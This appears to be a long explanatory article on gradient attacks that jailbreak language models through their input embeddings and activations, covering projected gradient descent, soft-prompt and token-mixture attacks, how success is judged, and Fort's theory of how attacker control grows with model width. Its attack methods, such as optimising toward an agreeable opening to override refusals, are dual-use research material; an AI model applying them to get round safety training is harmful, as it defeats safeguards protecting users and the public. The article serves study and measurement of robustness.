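# Gradient attacks on language models through their embeddings, and how their success changes with model size

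## How a language model reads text and what an attacker can change

A large language model is a program that continues text. It does arithmetic on long lists of numbers, called vectors, and anyone who has the model's trained parameters, or weights, can change those vectors while it runs. In a gradient attack, the attacker uses calculus to find which changes push the model towards a chosen output, such as an answer to a request that its developer trained it to refuse. Researchers built the first attacks of this kind against image classifiers in 2013, and by 2023 they were using them on the vectors inside chat models. The attacks matter most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and run the weights and so has everything the calculation needs.

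### From a request to an answer

A fixed piece of software called the tokenizer first cuts a request, such as "How do I forge a passport?", into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This request might become seven tokens, counting the question mark. Each token has a number in the model's vocabulary. Vocabularies usually contain between 10,000 and several hundred thousand tokens, according to Fort's *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023). OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 201,088 for that pair of open-weight models.

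The token numbers are only labels, so the model replaces each one with a vector. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes this as a lookup in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. Each row is a token's embedding and contains d numbers, where d is the model's width. A text of seven tokens becomes seven of these vectors.

Those vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 24 of them in the smaller gpt-oss model and 36 in the larger. In each layer an attention step brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward step processes each position by itself. Both add their result to the vector already there:

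h(l) = h(l−1) + attention(l) + feed-forward(l)

Here h(l) is the vector at one position after layer l. These vectors are called activations, and the embedding is the first one. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to score every vocabulary entry, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. For example, "I" (as in "I can't help with that") might get 0.97 and "Sure" 0.001. The software picks a token, often at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a 300-token answer takes 300 runs.

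A model produces a refusal the same way it produces any other continuation, with no separate step that marks a request as forbidden. Developers make refusals probable through further training. The two usual methods, according to Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, are supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from example answers, and preference optimisation, where it learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. They suspect that this training mostly shifts the output probabilities and leaves the model's internal representations much as they were. This hypothesis would explain why a modest change to those representations can bring back an answer the model no longer gives when asked.

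Developers also no longer aim only for refusal. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and rewards whatever help the model can safely give. A model trained this way may answer a questionable request with harmless general information, which makes successful attacks harder to count.

### Why a gradient reaches an embedding but not a word

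An attacker rarely needs to spell out the harmful answer. A short affirmative opening is usually enough of a target, because a model that has begun a reply agreeably tends to continue agreeably. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) exploit this tendency in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*.

The attacker scores the current input with a loss, a single number that falls as the target becomes more probable. The standard loss sums −log p over the target's tokens, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token. A token with probability 0.001 adds 6.9 to the loss, while one with probability 0.5 adds 0.7.

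The gradient of the loss with respect to the input embeddings has one entry for every number in those vectors. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes when that number changes slightly and the others stay fixed. During training, developers compute the gradient with respect to the weights and use it to improve the model. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the same method to compute the gradient with respect to the embeddings. Because every step from the embeddings to the loss is differentiable, one backward pass through the model gives all the entries.

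The gradient calculation stops at the lookup table because a derivative describes the effect of an arbitrarily small change, and a token can't be changed by a small amount. Tokens 4,711 and 4,712 may be unrelated, and no token lies between them. An attacker confined to real text must therefore search over combinations of tokens, and seven positions with 201,088 options each allow about 10³⁷ prompts. Gradients can still help the attacker choose which swaps to try, and greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the best-known token-level search, uses them this way.

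### Projected gradient descent

The method comes from work on images, where the input is already a list of continuous numbers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to a picture's pixels that would make a classifier assign a label they chose. They found one for every sample they tried, usually too faint to see. Random noise was much less effective, which shows that the direction of the change matters. A classifier still got 51% of handwritten digits right when noise made them hardly readable, but optimised changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero.

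*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced that slow search with one step. Their method computes the gradient of the classifier's loss, keeps only its sign at each pixel, and moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. A simple digit classifier misclassified 99.9% of the images altered this way.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied the version with many steps, projected gradient descent (PGD):

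new x = Π( x + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x) )

The step size is α, and Π projects the point back to the nearest point in a permitted set, typically everything within some distance of the original input. That distance is the perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues add the gradient to raise the loss on the correct label. An attacker steering a language model towards a chosen text subtracts the gradient to lower the loss on that text.

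For example, suppose an embedding is (2, 1), the budget is a straight-line distance of 1, and the gradient at that point is (−3, −4). For simplicity, the steps here use the full gradient and not just its signs. A downhill step of 0.4 times the gradient leads to (3.2, 2.6), which is 2 away from the start and exceeds the budget. The projection pulls the point halfway back, to (2.6, 1.8). If the gradient there is (−2.25, 0), the next step leads to (3.5, 1.8), and projection brings the point back to about (2.88, 1.47). The point is still 1 away from the start, but it has moved along the edge of the permitted circle to a place with a lower loss.

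PGD became the standard test because it seems hard to beat with gradients alone. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Their evidence came from small image networks and may not apply to language models.

How one measures the budget also matters, especially when comparing models of different sizes. A limit on the change to each number lets an attacker move a vector farther in a wider model. Changing every number by 0.01 moves a vector a distance of 0.32 at width 1,024 and 0.64 at width 4,096. Two experiments can therefore both keep "the budget" fixed across sizes while one fixes the change per number and the other fixes the total distance.

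### Four places to intervene

All four kinds of attack require white-box access, where the attacker knows the model's weights and architecture and can use them to compute gradients. Someone with that access could also fine-tune the weights to remove the model's refusals. The attacks differ in what the attacker ends up with.

The least restricted approach adds free vectors to the prompt. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) leave the request unchanged, append extra vectors after it and optimise all of these vectors together. They don't limit the size of the vectors, because they want to know the worst a model can do, so the method is plain gradient descent with no projection step. They avoid altering the request's own embeddings because doing so risks overfitting and can degrade the quality of the answer. The vectors they find don't correspond to words, so nobody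 can type them into a chat window. They also don't transfer directly to another model, because its embedding space is different.

A second approach shifts the embeddings of the request itself by a limited amount instead of adding new vectors. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) let each token's embedding move within a small ball around its original position. They set the ball's radius relative to the average size of the model's embeddings. As a defense, they train models to behave safely under these shifts. The shifted embeddings again don't correspond to any text.

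An attacker can use gradients to find adversarial text by optimizing mixtures of tokens. In *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) give every position a set of weights over the vocabulary, for instance 0.7 of one word and 0.3 of another, and feed the model the blend. The weights can change smoothly, so the attacker can adjust them using gradients. One projection keeps them non-negative and summing to one, and another pushes them towards a single token. Finally, the attacker takes the token with the largest weight at each position, which gives a string that anyone can type. The attacker needs white-box access to find this string but not to use it. Schwinn and colleagues noted in 2023 that text attacks built on small open models had already worked on large closed ones.

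The attacker can also alter activations in later layers. Gu and colleagues add a vector to the activation at one chosen layer, and repeat this for every token the model generates. They rescale the vector to match the activation's mean and spread. By their formula, the added vector is as long as the activation, although they call such changes small. The attacker must control the computation while the model is producing its answer, and the attack produces no text that could be copied and reused.

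Vectors that nobody can type may still find a way into a system that its owner runs. Fort points to two routes. Some retrieval systems encode documents and insert them into the model as vectors, so whoever controls the retrieval pipeline controls those vectors. Some models that accept pictures insert encoded images between the text embeddings in the same way. (Fort writes of "activations" throughout, but the ones he attacks are those at the model's input, in other words embeddings.)

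### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the attacked model gives an answer judged harmful. The rate depends heavily on who or what judges the answers.

The judge that needs the least computation checks replies against a list of phrases. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts a reply as a success if it contains none of 30 refusal phrases, is at least ten characters long and is not an error message or a block by the provider. This kind of rule misses harmful answers that include an apology, and it counts nonsense as a success. Nonsense is a particular problem with small models. *Beyond the Tip of Efficiency* (2025) reports that they sometimes gave replies unrelated to the prompt, which noticeably inflated rule-based scores.

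The alternative is to have a second language model judge the reply. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced instructions for such a judge to give refusals zero and score other replies on how specific and convincing they are. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, used both keyword matching and a judge model to score the same attacks on three small open-weight models. When requests were translated into rarely used languages, keyword matching counted 144 of 150 attacks as successful (96.0%), while a judge model with the StrongREJECT instructions counted 4 (2.7%). They also read one model's 50 selected replies and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. Their study is small and claims no statistical significance, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

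Judge models can be unreliable. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two judges differed by about 30% on the success rate of attacks against the same models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked several judges against 6,642 human labels and found accuracy close to chance. The labels covered only replies that one automatic judge had already marked as harmful. This left out plain refusals, which any judge gets right, so the result understates the judges' overall accuracy. It is still a reason to doubt a judge that marks an attacked model's reply as harmful. Smaller models' replies were also slightly harder to judge, so an apparent effect of model size could come partly from the judge.

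The number of attempts also affects the success rate. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, ninety attempts give about 60%. By the same arithmetic, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies will flag at least one of ninety such replies about 60% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 50 unaltered requests from one model and counted a request as a success if any answer passed. The success rate was 100% by keywords, 50% by the judge model, and about 42% by an informal reading by hand.

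Embedding attacks offer many tries of this kind, since the attacker can read the model's output at every step of the optimisation. Schwinn and colleagues report a success rate of 68.5% when they count only the first reply that begins with the target, and 100% when they count any reply produced during the optimisation. In attacks on later layers, each layer is a separate try. Using random vectors, Gu and colleagues broke one 28-layer model on 89% of requests when success at any layer counted, and on 45% at the single best layer. Counting success at any layer gives the attacker more tries against a deeper model, which would make that model look weaker even if each of its layers were just as resistant as a shallower model's.

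In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and measure them accurately. Their analysis leaves out attacks that use the model's weights, but both conditions apply there too. A comparison between one model's keyword score over many tries and another model's judge score on a single try meets neither condition.

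Larger models could be easier to attack because they usually have wider vectors. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that, in a linear model, changing every input number by the same tiny amount shifts the output further when there are more numbers. But size could also favour the defender, since Mądry and colleagues found that image networks need considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary pictures.

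## Theory: why wider models should be easier to control

In 2023, Stanislav Fort expressed the suspected effect of width as a formula. He compared the information an attacker can put into a model's input vectors with the information needed to specify a chosen output text. Wider vectors hold more information, but specifying each output token takes the same amount in any model with the same vocabulary. An attacker who controls one vector should therefore be able to force a longer text from a wider model.

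### Counting bits

A bit is one yes-or-no choice, so *k* bits can distinguish 2^*k* possibilities. An embedding has *d* numbers of *p* bits each, where *p* is usually 16, so an attacker who controls *a* embeddings controls *a·d·p* bits.

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (Fort, 2025) treats the model as a classifier in which every possible continuation is its own class. A vocabulary of V tokens allows V^t continuations of t tokens, and picking one takes t·log₂V bits. Fort's models have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens, so specifying each output token takes about 15.6 bits.

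Suppose the model always outputs its most probable token, so that a given input always leads to the same text. Different texts then need different inputs. The attacker can't have an input for every possible text of t tokens unless

a·d·p ≥ t·log₂V

Real models fall well short of this limit. Fort accounts for the gap with one number, the attack resistance χ, which is how many input bits an attacker must control to fix one bit of output. If t_max is the longest text the attacker can dictate, then

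χ · t_max · log₂V = a·d·p

and rearranging gives

t_max = κa, where κ = dp / (χ log₂V)

The attack multiplier κ is the number of output tokens an attacker can dictate per embedding controlled.

In a model with d = 2,048, p = 16 and V = 50,304, one embedding holds 32,768 bits and specifying each output token takes 15.62 bits, so one embedding can control at most about 2,098 tokens. This limit assumes χ = 1, meaning each input bit controls one output bit. At χ = 16.3, the number drops to about 128 tokens, or roughly a paragraph. Fort got 16.3 by measuring κ in a model of this size and solving for χ, so recovering 128 is not evidence for the theory. The theory predicts κ for other models only if χ stays about the same across models, which Fort assumes.

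### What follows from the formula

If χ is constant, control grows in proportion to width, and the number of parameters doesn't matter in itself. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) lists the widths of Llama models, which rise from 2,048 at 1 billion parameters to 16,384 at 405 billion. The larger model has about 400 times as many parameters, but one of its vectors should control only eight times as many tokens.

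Control should also shrink when the attacker has less to work with or more to achieve. If the attacker can change only a fraction f of the numbers in each vector, and the same change must produce n different texts after n different prompts, the formula becomes

t_max = κfa/n

In the example above, an attacker who controls half of one vector and needs it to produce four texts could dictate about 16 tokens of each. The division by n comes from Fort's earlier work on images, where a single perturbation made a classifier assign n pictures to n labels of his choice. Dividing by n probably overstates the difficulty of a universal attack on refusals, since the attacker can aim for much the same agreeable opening on every request.

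An attacker confined to real tokens should be far weaker. Choosing a token supplies log₂V bits where choosing a vector supplies d·p, so the multiplier falls to

κ_token = κ · log₂V / (dp) = 1/χ

At width 512, a token is therefore about 500 times weaker than a vector. (Fort gives the number of possible vectors at this width as 2^2048, but his formula gives 2^8192.) With χ around 16, the attacker would need about 16 real tokens to control one output token. The formula no longer includes width, so the argument gives no reason to expect wider models to be easier to control through text.

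Finding the right tokens is a separate difficulty. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that finding the best text prompt is NP-hard, even with a limit on the prompt's length, so no known method solves every case quickly. For a single question and answer, deciding whether a good enough prompt exists is also NP-hard. These are worst-case results, and attackers often find a usable prompt without finding the best one.

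### The same ceiling from text compression

Kuratov and colleagues reached Fort's ceiling from a different direction. They wanted to know how much text they could pack into one input vector and get back out, and they bound it by

L ≤ d·b / log₂|V|

Here L is the number of tokens, b is the bits per number and |V| is the vocabulary size. This is Fort's formula with one vector and χ = 1. For a 2,048-wide vector and a vocabulary of 128,256, the formula gives about 1,931 tokens, slightly below the 2,098 above because a token from a larger vocabulary takes more bits to specify.

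Kuratov and colleagues define a model's capacity utilisation as the share of this ceiling that it reaches, which is roughly 1/χ. Utilisation varied widely among models with the same ceiling, and it was lower in older models of around a billion parameters than in newer ones. They suggest that how well a model was trained affects how much of a vector it can use. If so, χ isn't a constant, and two models of equal width can differ in how easily an attacker controls them.

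Their work also shows that counting tokens can be misleading. Specifying a token takes log₂V bits when the model gives every token the same probability. A token to which the model gives probability q takes only −log₂q bits, which is 1 bit when q is 0.5. Kuratov and colleagues found that a vector could store a text perfectly if the text's total number of bits, counted this way, stayed below a threshold specific to the model. Ordinary prose is more predictable than random words, so it takes fewer bits per token. Fort used random tokens as targets, which keeps the number of bits per token close to the maximum.

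### The older argument from images

Fort traces his idea to research on image classifiers, including the 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues. A standard image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours contains 150,528 numbers, and a classifier for the ImageNet collection sorts it into one of 1,000 classes, a choice that takes only about 10 bits. Fort pictures the space of inputs as divided into one region per class. When there are far more dimensions than classes, a region tends to border on regions of every other class, so a short step in the right direction reaches any of them, whereas most regions don't touch when there are more classes than dimensions. This is hard to test with image datasets, because their number of classes is fixed and small. With a language model, Fort could make the target as long as he liked, up to about 1,000 tokens, or 2^16,000 classes.

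Goodfellow and colleagues themselves made a different argument, that tiny changes to many numbers add up. If a classifier's score is a weighted sum of d input numbers and the weights have average size m, changing every number by ε in the helpful direction moves the score by ε·d·m, which grows with d. But if the attacker can move the input only a fixed total distance r, ε can be only r/√d, and the score moves by r·m·√d. If the weights are also smaller in wider models, in proportion to 1/√d, this shift doesn't grow with d. So this argument favours the attacker of a wide model only under some ways of measuring the limit on the total change, while Fort's argument doesn't include such a limit.

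### What a trained prefix can and cannot do

Counting bits shows that some outputs must be out of reach, but it can't show that a model can use the bits it receives. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, prove that a transformer can in principle use nearly all of them. They construct one in which a single input vector can select any of the V^N possible texts of N tokens, whereas a single real token could select at most V. The vector has N numbers, each storing one output token, which the model reads off. With 16-bit numbers and a vocabulary of about 50,000, χ is close to 1.

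Nobody trains models to work as lookup tables, though. For a model whose weights are already fixed, Petrov and colleagues show that a prefix, meaning vectors placed before the input, has a much more limited effect on an attention step. Attention computes a weighted average over positions. If a model gives one word a weight of 0.6 and another 0.4, a prefix that takes half the attention leaves them with 0.3 and 0.2. The ratio between the two words stays the same. For a prefix of one vector s, the output of the step at a given position becomes

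new output = α·W·s + (1 − α)·old output

where α is the share of attention that the prefix takes and W is a fixed matrix of the model. The prefix pulls the output in one constant direction, and the text affects only the strength of the pull. A longer prefix offers more directions, but Petrov and colleagues found that trained prefixes hardly made use of them.

They tested this on small models. One model had learned to sort digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Retraining all its weights taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while training only a prefix for that task gave 0%. Another model had learned four tasks but had no way to tell which one was wanted, so it got each right about a quarter of the time. Adding a one-vector prefix raised its accuracy on the chosen task to at least 90%. With a prefix, a deeper model could combine two skills it had learned, sorting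 and adding one, with 93% accuracy, but it got only 1% on a task that required counting, which it had never learned.

A prefix can thus bring out what a model has already learned, which is usually enough for an attacker, but it is a poor way to teach the model something new. Petrov and colleagues conclude from the success of adversarial prompts that current safety training masks undesirable skills without removing them. This fits Gu and colleagues' suspicion that safety training mostly shifts output probabilities.

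In its strict form, their result covers only a single attention step, and the pull from one layer can change what the next layer attends to. It also doesn't necessarily cover free vectors placed after the request, which is where Schwinn and colleagues put theirs. Even for prefixes, *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that the overall attention pattern changes more as the prefix gets longer relative to the input. Prefix-tuning in these studies also usually sets vectors at every layer. Training only the input embeddings performed significantly worse in *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), which introduced the method.

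Other proofs are more favourable to the attacker. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) shows that a one-layer transformer with random, untrained weights can approximate any function from a broad class of continuous functions if it gets the right prefix. Each prefix vector acts as a stored example, and the model averages the stored answers, giving more weight to examples close to the query. This doesn't contradict Petrov and colleagues, because a query can shift its attention among many prefix vectors even though the prefix can't change how the query divides its attention across the rest of the input.

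Hsu and Lai also find a benefit from width that Fort's count doesn't include. With random attention weights, the main term in the size of the prefix vectors falls in proportion to 1/√d, so a wider model needs smaller vectors for the same effect. When the embedding and output steps are also random, this term falls even faster, but another term grows with √d. The result suggests that width could help attacks with a perturbation budget, but the model in the proof has one layer and returns a single number, so it is much simpler than a chat model.

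Such results show that suitable vectors exist, but not that they are practical. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* that one published construction would need a prefix of more than 10^(10^640) numbers to memorise two short examples. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) shows that, under certain assumptions, a one-layer transformer cannot memorise some pairs of examples ending in the same token, however long the prefix is.

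The closest formal parallel to Fort's law is Meyer and colleagues' own theorem, which holds for any fixed transformer whose input vectors have limited size. In such a model, nearly identical prefixes can't produce clearly different outputs. Meyer and colleagues therefore count how many clearly different prefixes fit into the permitted space and compare that with the number of outputs the attacker might want. They conclude that the number of examples a prefix can make a model memorise grows at most in proportion to the prefix's length. This agrees with t_max = κa but doesn't support the claim about width, because the output vectors they count are as wide as the input vectors, so the width cancels. They also prove that a prefix of any length can convey only a limited amount of information, so the linear growth must eventually level off.

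### Testing the argument

The weakest part of Fort's theory is χ. No one has derived it from a model's design, and its measured value also depends on everything the count leaves out. For example, if only 4 of the 16 bits in each number affect the output, a measured χ of 16 reflects a resistance of 4. A poor search for the attack vectors would also raise χ. Fort expects adversarial training to change it, and his estimates for eight ordinary models already range from 15 to 49.

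Depth matters too. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) cut pretrained models down to their first few layers, repaired each one with a little training, and counted how many tokens a single vector could make it reproduce perfectly. For Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the average rose from 119 tokens with one layer to 774 with all 36. Width, precision and vocabulary stayed the same, so in Fort's terms χ fell by a factor of 6.5. SmolLM2-1.7B did better with eight layers than with its full 24, but extra layers generally helped. Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so a rise in κ with size doesn't by itself show that width is the cause.

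The count also assumes that the attacker can set each number to any value, which a budget prevents. Suppose the budget leaves each number 16 evenly spaced values, or 4 bits, in a model of width 1,024, so the attacker has 4,096 bits per vector. At width 4,096, the same total distance allows each number only half the range, which leaves 8 values, or 3 bits, and gives the attacker 12,288 bits per vector. The attacker's bits have tripled while the width has quadrupled. If the budget instead set a fixed limit on each number, the bits would also quadruple.

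For safety, the most important difference is between dictating a text and overcoming a refusal. An attacker who dictates every token of a harmful answer must already have the answer. Attackers usually want the model to supply it, which may take very few bits. If a model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.001 as its first word, making that word certain takes about 10 bits of output. At χ = 16.3, this requires 163 bits of input, or about ten 16-bit numbers. A vector of width 512 has about 50 times that many bits, so increasing the width to 2,048 adds capacity the attacker doesn't need. Refusal may also depend on only a few directions in the activations, which would make it even easier to overcome.

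A vector that makes a model recite text well can even make the model's answers less useful. In a multiple-choice test where the model picks the best continuation of a passage, Tarasov and colleagues preceded each passage with a vector optimised to make the model recite that passage. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 62% to 41%, even though the passage was still in the prompt. A high κ therefore shows that an attacker can force a model to produce particular words, not that the attacker can get it to use its knowledge.

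## Experiments that make a model recite a chosen text

Fort measured κ, the number of output tokens an attacker can dictate per input vector, on eight models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Other researchers have since run similar tests on models with up to 8 billion parameters. The attacker's control tends to grow with model width, but the results also depend heavily on the model family and on how well the researchers searched for the vectors.

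### Fort's measurements

For each trial, Fort drew the tokens of a context and a target at random from the model's vocabulary, so the target was gibberish that the model would be unlikely to produce otherwise. He then added a perturbation to the embeddings of the first *a* context tokens and adjusted it for 300 steps with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each number in the perturbation. He set no limit on the perturbation's size.

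Fort gave the model the correct earlier tokens at each position and scored a trial by the share of target tokens that the model ranked first. This share is close to 1 for short targets and falls towards 0 for long ones. He fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and took t_max to be the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A t_max of 128 therefore means that the model gets about 64 of 128 tokens right.

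On Pythia-1.4B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, t_max was 124 tokens with one vector, 262 with two, 511 with four and 910 with eight. It grew nearly in proportion to the number of vectors, as Fort expected. When a single perturbation had to produce eight different targets after eight different contexts, t_max dropped to 17, about an eighth of 124.

The slope of the line through such results is κ, from which Fort calculated the attack resistance χ, the number of input bits needed to fix one bit of output:

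| Model | Parameters | Width (d) | κ | χ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 33 million | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Pythia-70M | 70 million | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
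| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |

Fort calls χ "remarkably stable" and puts it between about 16 and 25 across model sizes and families. His table shows a wider spread, with Phi-1 at nearly twice the upper figure. The value for Pythia-160M is also uncertain, because he gives its κ as 36.2 in one place and 31.2 in another.

The Pythia models follow the predicted trend overall. A straight line fitted to the five models on logarithmic scales has a slope of 1.0, as proportional growth requires. Fort doesn't report this fit, and with five points its standard error is about 0.2. The result for TinyStories-33M, a model trained on simple stories, also suggests that width matters more than the number of parameters. It has half as many parameters as Pythia-70M but wider vectors, and its κ is slightly higher.

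Microsoft's Phi models are harder to reconcile with the theory. Phi-1, Phi-1.5 and Pythia-1.4B have the same width and almost the same vocabulary size, so a constant χ would give them the same κ, but the measured values are 43, 78 and 128 respectively. Phi-1 also has a lower κ than Pythia-410M, which is half as wide. Something other than width can evidently change an attacker's control threefold, while control varies only about fivefold across the whole range of Pythia models.

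Pythia-2.8B doesn't fit either. If it had the same χ as Pythia-1.4B, its κ would be about 160, but Fort measured 105.

### Real tokens and long gaps

Fort compared vectors with real tokens only on Pythia-70M. Starting from a random context of 40 tokens, he tried every vocabulary entry in the first position, kept the one that made the target most probable, then moved to the next position. He needed about 12 input tokens to force one chosen output token, 17 to force two and 33 to force four. From these results he calculated an average κ of about 0.12, or eight input tokens for each output token, whereas one free vector controls 24 output tokens.

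The ratio between the two multipliers is about 0.005. The predicted ratio is 0.002, which Fort considers a close match given how simple the theory is. (His average gives the most weight to the least precise estimates. The usual weighting would give a κ of about 0.09 and a ratio of 0.004.) A vector was therefore about 200 times as powerful as a token, and the extra bits it holds could explain most of this advantage.

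The comparison has two weaknesses. Choosing one token at a time can miss better combinations, so real tokens may be more powerful than Fort found, which would put the ratio further from the theory's prediction. He also used only one model, so he couldn't test whether attackers limited to text really gain nothing from greater width.

Fort also put random tokens between the attacked vector and the target. In Pythia-70M, κ stayed at about 24 for gaps of up to roughly 100 tokens, then declined with the logarithm of the gap, reaching about 8 at 2,000 tokens. Tarasov and colleagues found no such decline in a larger model, SmolLM2-1.7B. They placed one vector before a passage of ordinary prose and optimised the vector to make the model recite the text that followed the passage. The model could recite about 360 tokens whether the passage was 128 or 1,024 tokens long. The difference might come from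 the model's size or from the use of real prose, but in both experiments the vector could still control text more than 1,000 tokens later.

### One vector for a passage of a book

Kuratov and colleagues put one trainable vector in front of a text, kept the model's weights fixed, and optimised the vector for up to 5,000 steps to make the text probable. They counted a length as reached if the model, again given the correct earlier tokens, predicted more than 99% of the tokens, a much stricter standard than Fort's 50%. For each length they used 50 passages from PG-19, a collection of books from Project Gutenberg.

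One vector could make Pythia-160M recite 80 tokens and Pythia-1.4B recite 160. The Llama models recited far more, with 512 tokens at 1 billion parameters, 1,024 at 3 billion and 1,568 at 8 billion. The texts came from books the models may have seen in training, so Kuratov and colleagues repeated the test with fan fiction published after October 2024. The lengths were almost the same, so memorisation of the books doesn't explain the result.

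As in Fort's experiments, models of equal width differed widely. Among those with 2,048-dimensional vectors, OPT-1.3B reached 128 tokens, OLMo-1B reached 384, and Llama-3.2-1B and Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B both reached 512. Mamba-1.4B, which has no attention step, also reached 512, so the effect doesn't depend on attention.

Extra vectors helped almost in proportion. With 16 of them, Llama-3.2-1B could reproduce 7,168 tokens, or 448 per vector.

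In these tests, the model received the correct preceding text as it predicted each token. *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (Mezentsev and Oseledets, 2025) removed that text. The model was given one trained vector followed by many copies of another, and had to predict every token in a single pass. On random words, the three Llama models reproduced up to 256, 362 and 512 tokens, from smallest to largest. Three Pythia models, from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, all reached about 90.

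### A cross-check on width

Kuratov and colleagues report figures that allow a direct test of Fort's formula, though neither paper carries it out. The figures give each vector's information gain, which is how many fewer bits the model needs to specify the text with the vector than without it. The vector holds 16d bits, so dividing 16d by the information gain gives an estimate of χ. Random words suit this calculation best because the model can predict little of such a text unaided.

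The unit needs checking first. Machine-learning software usually computes losses with natural logarithms, which gives nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits. Kuratov and colleagues state that their gains are in bits, and two comparisons support them:

- **Random words:** On Pythia-160M their gain is 8.2 per token gained, while Mezentsev and Oseledets report 5.6 per token for similar text. The ratio is 1.45, as it should be if the first figure is in bits and the other in nats. For other models the ratio varies from 1.2 to 2.0, so this is weak evidence.
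- **Books:** On Llama-3.2-1B their gain is about 4.1 per token. Tarasov and colleagues found that SmolLM2-1.7B needs 3.6 to 4.1 bits per token for text from the same collection. If Kuratov and colleagues' figure were in nats, it would equal 6 bits, which is too much for ordinary prose.

A mistake about the unit would change every estimate of χ by the same factor, so it wouldn't affect comparisons between models.

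The width of Llama-3.2-3B also needs correcting. Kuratov and colleagues list it as 4,096, the same as the 8B model, but the specifications in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) give 3,072. With the corrected width, the results for random words are:

| Model | Width (d) | Tokens reproduced | Information gain (bits) | 16d ÷ gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 65 | 501 | 24.5 |
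| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 72 | 630 | 26.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 139 | 1,108 | 29.6 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 141 | 1,026 | 39.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 316 | 2,265 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3,072 | 460 | 3,383 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 792 | 4,541 | 14.4 |

The Llama models give the clearest support for Fort's formula in these experiments. The estimate of χ is nearly constant across them. From the smallest model to the largest, width and information gain both double, while the number of parameters rises about eightfold.

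It also undermines one of Kuratov and colleagues' conclusions. They believed that the 3B and 8B models had the same width, so they inferred that the larger one uses its vectors better and that the number of parameters matters independently of width. χ for the 3B model would be 19.4 with the uncorrected width, but with the correct one, all three models reach 15% to 16% of their theoretical ceiling on random words.

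The close agreement is probably partly a coincidence, since gains for individual texts varied by around 20%, and on books the estimate of χ fell from 15.5 for the smallest Llama to 13.5 for the largest. Depth also remains a possible explanation, because the three models have 16, 28 and 32 layers.

Other experiments on the same three models give mixed support. Mezentsev and Oseledets' counts of 256, 362 and 512 tokens are each about an eighth of the model's width, although they only tried lengths about 40% apart. But when Tarasov and colleagues required perfect reproduction, on ten books per model, they measured gains of 1,500, 3,074 and 3,028 bits, which give estimates of 22, 16 and 22. These results show no sign that the 8B model's extra width helped. In a later run with 50 books, the 8B model gained 4,391 bits, which lowers its estimate to 15.

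### Why Pythia-2.8B falls short

In the Pythia family, the same calculation gives a χ that rises with size and is highest for Pythia-2.8B. Fort and Kuratov et al. therefore both found that model unusually hard to control given its width, although they used different targets, success criteria and numbers of optimisation steps.

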